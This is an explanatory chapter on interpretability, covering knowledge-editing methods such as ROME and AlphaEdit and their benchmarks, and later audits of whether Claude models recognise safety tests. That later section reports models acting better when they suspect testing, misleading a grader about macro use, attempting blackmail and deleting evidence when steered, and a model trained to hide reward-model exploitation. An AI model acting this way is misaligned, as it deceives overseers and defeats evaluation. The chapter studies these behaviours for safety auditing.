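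Suppose an invented MLP has two neurons and two outputs, the first promoting "Paris" and the second "Rome". The key for the Eiffel Tower is $(1, 1)$ and the key for the Louvre is $(1, 0)$. The first neuron is active in many texts and the second in few, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Before the edit,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives $(3, 0)$, or "Paris", for both landmarks. The new value for the tower is $(0, 3)$, so its output has to change by $(-3, 3)$. Here $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9,\, 1)$ and the denominator is 10/9, which gives

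$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.7 & -2.7 \\ 0.3 & 2.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tower's key now retrieves $(0, 3)$, and the Louvre's retrieves $(2.7, 0.3)$, which is still clearly "Paris". Without $C$, the Louvre's key would have retrieved $(1.5, 1.5)$, a tie. The matrix $C$ moves most of the change onto the neuron that other texts rarely use.

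### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, a follow-up from the same group, fits a batch of keys and values at once and spreads the change over several layers. It can insert thousands of facts in one pass.

In ROME, $C$ only discourages changes to other facts. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, rules out such changes for a chosen sample of keys, $K_0$. It computes a projection $P$ onto the directions perpendicular to every key in the sample, called the null space, and allows only changes of the form $\Delta P$. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

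$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the protected keys retrieve exactly what they did before. Within that limit, AlphaEdit minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps new edits from undoing old ones, and the third keeps the change small.

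In the invented example, protecting the Louvre leaves only the second neuron free. If we ignore the third term, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which gives $(0, 3)$ for the tower and exactly $(3, 0)$ for the Louvre. But a third subject with the key $(0, 1)$, which nobody thought to protect, moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(-3, 3)$. Protecting that one as well would leave no direction for the edit to use. Real MLPs have thousands of neurons and so far more room, but the guarantee still covers only the sample.

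### What the usual scores measure

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that a model initially finds unlikely. They use three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings. The neighbourhood score, often called locality or specificity, uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as the Louvre, and counts how often the model still prefers it. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

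| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed on rewordings, while ROME did well on all three scores. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, and its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, didn't change. The vaccine claim is false but consistent with the edit, and none of the three scores would count it as an error.

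Efficacy compares only two answers, so a model could give "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" and still write something else. Other scores can also be misleading. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested WISE, an editor that keeps its edits in a side memory. The testing software scored 141 of 147 edits (95.9%) as successful, but when the model wrote its answers freely, only 66.7% contained the new fact.

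The scores also don't measure most of what follows from a fact. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs its own edit. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether the consequences of an edit carry over while other facts about the subject survive. With 100 edits to GPT-J, Singh found that ROME scored 0.13, compared with 0.07 for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.15, no better than the unedited model. Putting retrieved facts in the prompt scored about 0.40 and 0.44 on the two models. That method also beat Singh's own editor, which makes the comparison more believable.

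### Facts that the model has to combine

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested edited models on questions that chain two to four facts, such as who is the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model answered 61.5% of direct questions about the edited facts correctly but only 12.5% of the chained ones. The figures were 46.8% and 8.5% for MEMIT, and 48.7% and 9.5% for AlphaEdit.

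Editing may not explain all of this gap. GPT-2 XL is a small model from 2019 and would probably fail many of these chains even without an edit. Zhao and colleagues also ran the three editors as baselines for their own method, so they had little incentive to tune them.

In 2024, Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation now known as "hopping too late". To name the country of the world's tallest building, a model first has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then look up where it is. It seems to take the first step in early layers and the second in later ones, which would fit the graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If an edit stores the Burj Khalifa's new location in an early layer, the model may not identify the building until after that layer.

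He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this by making ROME edits at different depths of GPT-J. The table gives accuracy on two-step questions, in per cent:

| Layers edited | Edit to the first fact | Edit to the second fact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 |

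Edits worked better in an early layer for the first fact and in a late layer for the second, as the explanation predicts. The second result is striking because edits at layer 20 did much worse on direct questions. The model correctly answered only 28.1% of reworded questions about the second fact after an edit at layer 20, compared with 79.7% after one at layer 5.

The bottom row shows He and colleagues' proposed repair, which inserts the same fact into six layers so that a copy is available whenever needed. This roughly doubled the average, but I think some of the gain has an explanation less favourable to the method.

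If the edit puts the Burj Khalifa in Spain, the right answer to the two-step question is "Spain", the word the edit inserted. A model that had started to say "Spain" whenever the topic came up would therefore score well without combining the two facts. He et al. report that edited models tend to give the edited answer regardless of the question. With six layers edited, accuracy on the unedited first question, which asks for the tallest building, fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, and the neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0. When the edit changed the first fact instead, so that the inserted word was not the final answer, editing six layers did worse than editing layer 5 alone.

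Zhao and colleagues tried a different repair. They used attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the circuit for a chained prompt, then trained small changes only in that circuit. This raised accuracy on chained questions to 49.0% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 25.6% for similar training across the whole model. However, their method needs a chained prompt to find the circuit, and ROME isn't given one.

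### Damage from repeated edits

Even one ROME edit can break a model. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fiftyfold. Similar edits about Sri Lanka and Germany did not cause this damage. This fits earlier findings that the collapse occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In the China edit, the denominator of ROME's formula and the size of the update were both outside their usual ranges by a factor of about 1,000.

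R-ROME, a revision of ROME from 2024, aims to prevent these collapses and make repeated edits more stable. It didn't hold up in a test by Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, who applied CounterFact edits one after another. Their scores are stricter than the original ones. Reliability and generality require the model to give the new answer to the edited question and to rewordings of it, and locality requires its answers to unrelated questions to stay the same. The results are in per cent:

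| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| R-ROME | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.4 | 64.1 | 53.3 |

Singh's test, from August 2026, reproduced the previous finding for ROME but not for MEMIT. After 25 ROME edits in a row, both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had lost all the earlier edits and scored zero on locality. MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J at every point Singh recorded. MEMIT may last longer before it fails, or the two tests may have used different settings. Singh worked alone and relies on his own logs, so the result needs repeating.

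In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the original AlphaEdit code and made 2,000 edits to each of three models. On Llama 3 8B, they measured an efficacy of 99.3%, against 98.9% in the original paper, and the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores also matched closely. But fluency, which falls when the edited model's writing becomes repetitive, was 569, against 622 in the original paper. Consistency, which compares that writing with reference texts, was 3.4 instead of 32.4, and they could not find the reason.

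The neighbourhood score on Llama 3 8B fell from 89.5% before the edits to 69.0% after them. AlphaEdit's proof doesn't rule this out, because the neighbouring facts need not be in the protected sample. When Suresh and Hariharan made more edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on two general tests and weakened the models' refusal of unsafe requests. The results were less consistent on newer models, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to differences in architecture that the method doesn't account for.

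### Uses and tools

Methods that leave the weights unchanged are currently strong alternatives to weight editing for correcting facts in a working product. In the sequential test above, Jung and colleagues also ran their own method, which retrieves stored corrections and adds them to the prompt. It scored 99.7% for reliability and 97.8% for locality.

Editing has a clearer role in removing knowledge from a model, which retrieval can't do. A researcher can lower the probability of the true answer instead of raising the probability of a false one. But a low probability on the tested prompts doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Since ROME's edits work in one direction, a model that no longer completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle" might still name the Space Needle when someone asks about landmarks in Seattle.

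EasyEdit is a library that gives many editing methods a common interface and a shared set of tests. When its sequential editing option is off, it restores the original weights before returning the model, so anyone who then generates text is testing the unedited model, which newcomers may not realise. Singh found this while checking his own results.

KnowledgeDebugger, which Benz and colleagues built on EasyEdit, lets people try edits in a graphical interface without writing code. It shows the logit lens's top ten tokens at each layer before and after an edit, along with the rank of the new answer, a causal trace, the size of the update and the model's perplexity. Benz and colleagues intend it for exploring single examples before running larger experiments.

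### Does a trace show which layer to edit?

Researchers also use edits to test claims about where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly where causal tracing had shown the largest effect. They took the match as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store facts.

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the trace for a particular fact predicts the best layer for editing that fact. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. They then made ROME edits at layers spread through the model, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by

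$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should score higher at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in scores each factor explains:

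| Factors used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that, once the edited layer was known, causal tracing results added almost nothing to predictions of whether an edit would succeed. Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but edits within that range still worked.

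These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for the trace to predict. The paraphrase score is a better test because the choice of layer explains much less of its variation. Layer alone explained 27.9%, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%. The trace therefore seems to carry a little information about how well an edit generalises, but not enough to help choose a layer.

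Hase and colleagues also tested whether a trace is more useful for tasks other than inserting a false fact. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening a fact the model already has, and two other variants, using four editing methods. For erasing facts, the trace never added more than 0.3 percentage points. The largest gain in any variant was 3.2 points, in one designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edit has to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero, and even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

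### Competing explanations

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They admit that this is puzzling, because other work shows that swapping a transformer's layers seriously damages the model, which suggests that where information enters the stream matters.

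They also argue that tracing and editing show different things. A trace shows where activations carry information about the fact during a run, while an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. The location a trace identifies may therefore not be the best place to edit.

A third possibility is that traces of single facts are too unstable to predict anything. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts, and the peak fell at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. Zhang and Nanda's results, described earlier, show that the peak also depends on the type of corruption and the score used. This measurement error would weaken the correlation even if each fact had a fixed location. The tests with zeroed outputs and concentrated traces make this less likely to be the full explanation but don't rule it out.

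The choice of layer still matters. In the experiments by He and colleagues, moving an edit from layer 5 to layer 20 of GPT-J lowered the paraphrase score from 99.5 to 73.0, and results on the two-step questions also varied with depth. Causal tracing was also of some use to ROME's designers, because edits work better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as the average trace suggested. The experiments by Hase and colleagues cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

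### Why success doesn't show location

In its second step, ROME searches for any MLP output that makes the model produce "Rome". The search needs only a layer whose output can still affect the answer, whether or not that layer stored "Paris". Most layers qualify.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading a successful edit can be. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 heads and made the model more truthful by adding vectors to their outputs. Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 random heads, which worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would take that comparison as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

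But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head on which the probe did badly would also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own, though the probes had not been very accurate on any of the five. The results from Hase and colleagues suggest the same is true of single facts, even though a fact might have a more definite location than a broad trait like truthfulness.

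An edited fact may also reach the output by a different route from the original. Before an edit, the logit lens showed "South", from "South Africa", becoming GPT-2 XL's top prediction for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 42. After Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. This one example is what we would expect if the edit had added a strong new signal instead of replacing the old entry.

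A successful edit therefore supports the claim that changing the weights in this way changes the answer. To show that a layer stored the original fact, a researcher needs evidence from the unedited model. For example, the model might stop answering correctly when the researcher replaces that layer's output, but still answer correctly when the researcher replaces the output of other layers.

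## Combining tools in one investigation: does a model recognise that it is being tested?

Safety testers also need evidence about the unmodified model, but a test can change how the model behaves. Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations where it could do harm, such as an office whose emails contain material it could use for blackmail. If the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, the result is weak evidence about what it would do in a real office.

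Recent models often write that they suspect a test. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of scenarios, including blackmail. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, it explained that the model had often said the scenarios were tests and had probably recognised others as tests without saying so.

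Testers can discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. To look for unspoken recognition, they have to examine the model's internals.

### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on how it tested the model, describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and used it to compare the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They made the comparison on several sets of honeypots, scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct. On the main set, the feature whose activity grew most was one for fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text,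 fiction and discussions of AI safety were also among the ten that grew most on at least one set.

On the main set, the researchers measured features only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks about a test couldn't have caused the increase. This supports a fairly loose presence claim, because a feature can respond to text that looks artificial even if the model never concludes that it is being tested.

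They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model by changing the logits:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles every difference from the old one. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without saying so, but it could mean only that the new model is more inclined to talk about tests.

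To find out whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of prompts that contrasted, for example, a fictional scenario with a real one. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions, such as deleting evidence, along with the rate for the older Sonnet 4:

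| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the main honeypots, steering with any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some directions led to harmful actions. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random features with vectors of the same length. This reduced mentions of a test by less and never produced a harmful action, which is good evidence that the results don't come only from disturbing the model. The control closely matches only the ten tested directions that were features, because the other four vectors had different lengths.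 The researchers also chose the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text.

These results support the control claim that pushing against certain directions makes Sonnet 4.5 behave worse on some tests. It is less clear whether this happens because the model stops recognising that it is being tested. A vector might mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, but Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features seem to involve ethics.

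A more serious worry is that a feature for suspicious content could also help a model notice real fraud, so suppressing it might make the model less careful outside tests too.

Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. The steered model deleted them without discussing it, which is unusual for misconduct in these scenarios. But in another experiment, where a second model ran longer conversations, Sonnet 4.5 could still recognise a violation with the "fake" feature suppressed. It trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy.

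None of the suppression experiments made the final Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Sonnet 4, so recognising tests doesn't seem to account for all of its improvement. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had suppressed the same representations in Sonnet 4, which may also recognise some tests. The blogger thezvi argues separately, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, that the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use, where it could not have known that it was being tested.

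### Checking the unsteered model

If these features restrain a model in normal runs, their activity should help predict when it misbehaves. The researchers checked this on an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few other runs were left to study. They took ten responses to each of 100 honeypots and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Feature activity distinguished harmful from harmless responses only slightly better than chance.

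The features predicted behaviour even less well when measured on the prompt alone. That measurement is the same for all ten responses to a prompt, so it can reflect only differences between prompts. For example, an implausible scenario might activate the "fake" feature and also offer a less tempting opportunity. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour. This is weak evidence for mediation.

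### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Autoencoder features give researchers a fixed list of things to look for. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

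To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They flagged any transcript with at least one such explanation. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

They applied this to seven tests of alignment and nine of capability. On ten of these 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Two of 50 ordinary transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, also gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for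 the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for claude.ai conversations whose users had allowed training on their data.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag $1 - 0.994^{50}$, or 26%, of transcripts. The method can also miss recognition. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

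The verbaliser may also have inferred that a text came from a benchmark when the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser, which receives only one activation, has less to infer from than a model that rereads the whole transcript. This makes the problem less likely but still possible.

They also checked the measure by steering the model towards or away from representations of testing, which raised or lowered the measured rate on all six tests they tried. But if the activations they read still contained the added vector, the verbaliser may just have described that vector. In that case, the result would show that the tool can detect a representation of testing, but not that the model normally has one.

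The other check is more convincing because it changes only the prompt. A language model rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real use. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a question from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on every test, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

This is fairly good evidence that unspoken recognition was present in Opus 4.6. It doesn't show that the recognition changed what the model did. A model could recognise a programming benchmark and still solve the problems in the usual way.

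### Deleting words for a test

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* returned to Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens while the model read the blackmail scenario. The lens showed "leverage" at the emails about an affair and "survival" at the news that the company would shut the model down. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

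The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments that suggested an artificial situation, deleted the lens directions for these at every token in the middle and later layers, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 edited runs (7%), up from none without the edit. It still refused in most edited runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

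Unlike steering against a direction, deleting it can't overshoot, so this experiment avoids one weakness of the 2025 work. The result supports the claim that these directions together help restrain Sonnet 4.5 in this scenario. But the experiment compared the edited model only with the unedited one, and deleting 28 directions for unrelated words would have been a useful control.

Other examples from Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the deleted words are not specific to tests. "Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software vulnerability and report it as real. Removing "fake" may therefore weaken a model's representation of deception in general, including its own. Words such as "scenario" and "simulate" might also help a model imagine the consequences of an action. Blackmail could have increased after the deletion for any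 of these reasons.

It is also unclear whether silently recognising a test affects behaviour, or only writing about it does. Both kinds of suppression reduced both the internal representations and the model's written remarks about tests, and writing "this is a test" may itself lead a model to behave well. According to the published figures, the model didn't mention a test in about 52 of the 180 unedited runs, and none of these ended in blackmail either. If only the written remark mattered, we might expect about four of them to end in blackmail, based on the edited model's rate of 7%. The absence of blackmail suggests that silent recognition had an effect, or that the edit did some unrelated damage. The runs without a remark may also have differed in other ways.

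To help settle this, researchers could set the activity along these directions to the level it has when the prompt is rewritten to be more realistic, as with the "desperate" vector, and see how behaviour changes.

The lens also gives a second measurement of recognition in Opus 4.6. Gurnee and colleagues scored each activation by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. At the start of the model's turns in audit transcripts, a position that the verbaliser had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The average score fell on all eleven rewritten tests, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. The lens can't generate a false account of a benchmark, so this agreement makes it less likely that the whole pattern came from false output by the verbaliser. Both tools might still be responding to artificial-looking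 text rather than to a conclusion by the model that it is being tested.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear largely to separate tests from real use. The effect on behaviour has so far been modest. The separation alone would not show that the model recognises tests, because tests and real conversations also differ in topic and style.

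### Other uses in pre-release audits

The audit of Opus 4.6 also shows how researchers can use one tool to follow up a lead from another. Early snapshots of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, as when a user mentioned drinking vodka and the model replied in Russian. The verbaliser's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the language of the coming answer early on, but hardly ever other foreign languages.

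This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data. This is strong support because it comes from outside the model, though retraining without those examples would test the cause more directly. The Jacobian lens showed no words specific to Russian before "vodka". The lens could have missed the information, or the verbaliser could have guessed it from other clues.

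In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The explanations referred to deception only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

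The verbaliser also revealed a more worrying case in training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The verbaliser's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In real audits, nobody knows for certain what the model is hiding, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training texts described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

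The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, search the target's training data or use a sparse autoencoder or a verbaliser. To succeed, it had to not just find the target's odd habits but discover that the target knew they exploited documented errors in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a fixed rubric, which two researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports.

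Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a verbaliser and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The verbaliser also helped auditors that could search all the training data. It didn't help those that could search only the pretraining texts, because they usually searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. These auditors did better than those with all the data, which spent most of their time on data from later stages of training. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition.

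Most audits still failed at a success rate of 12–15%, and even this figure may be optimistic for two reasons. First, the researchers read a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for biases in reward models. Verbalisers trained on a later layer described individual biases but didn't mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers had changed an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but probably favours the verbaliser.

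The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the invented study. When it described a recipe as exploiting "known reward model biases", that description may have come from its weights rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because either source exposes the hidden motive, but it weakens the evidence that the target represented the motive while writing the recipe. The Jacobian lens provides better evidence. At the start of the target's answers, it showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words on all three types of prompt tested, including unrelated ones, but never for a version trained without the hidden motive.

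Gurnee and colleagues also gave an auditing agent the lens instead of the verbaliser and asked it to judge 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. This agent did about as well as one with the verbaliser on four transcripts, including one about recognising a test. It did worse on the Russian reply (6.0 out of 10 against 9.9) and on a task that rewarded even numbers (4.5 against 10.0). The answers counted as correct came from the verbaliser study, so on the Russian reply the agent lost points because the lens disagreed with the verbaliser, though nobody knows which was right.

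## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

When two explanations of how a model works conflict, researchers usually look for a test that one of them fails. Sometimes both pass, perhaps because the model has more than one way to reach an answer or because the test is too easy.

### What removals and restorations report

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each carry "France" to the end of the prompt "The capital of France is". The model might get by with either head, it might need both, or each head might supply half of the lead that "Paris" has over "Rome". In the table, 1 is the normal lead and 0 is no lead:

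| Experiment | Either head is enough | The model needs both | Each head adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A or B from a normal run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A or B in a damaged run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one component at a time misses interchangeable components, as Heimersheim and Nanda showed with their logic gates. Removing both heads shows that they matter, but the result is the same in all three columns, so it has to be compared with the results of removing each head alone. Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and roughly 32,000 connections, which form over 500 million pairs. Even testing every pair would miss a set of three interchangeable components.

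In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a test that takes less compute. It removes each connection from a clean run and also restores it in a damaged run. If only the removal has an effect, the connection belongs to a group that the model needs in full (an AND gate). If only the restoration has an effect, the connection has a substitute (an OR gate). If both have an effect, the connection's contribution adds to those of the other connections.

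Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2 small this way for the task with John and Mary, then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection did little further damage, and removing a single OR connection did little damage. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, as we would expect if they were backups. The sorting depends on thresholds, though, so a connection with a modest effect could pass one test and fail the other only because one threshold was stricter. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the same number of connections from each test.

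### Repair after a removal

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early sign that models can make up for missing components. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's answer. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers again.

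After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" might therefore lower that logit by only 0.6. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout.

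In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models in several families and found self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial and varied a lot from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation step, not from any backup. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head directly supplies 0.5. Removing the head also shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation step might divide by 49 instead of 50. The logit then becomes 9.5 × 50/49, or about 9.7, and the head seems to have contributed only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda put this effect at roughly 30%, but they describe that figure in one place as a share of the repair and in another as a share of the head's direct contribution. They suggest holding the normalisation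 factor fixed during an ablation and avoiding ablation with zeros, which tends to change the factor most.

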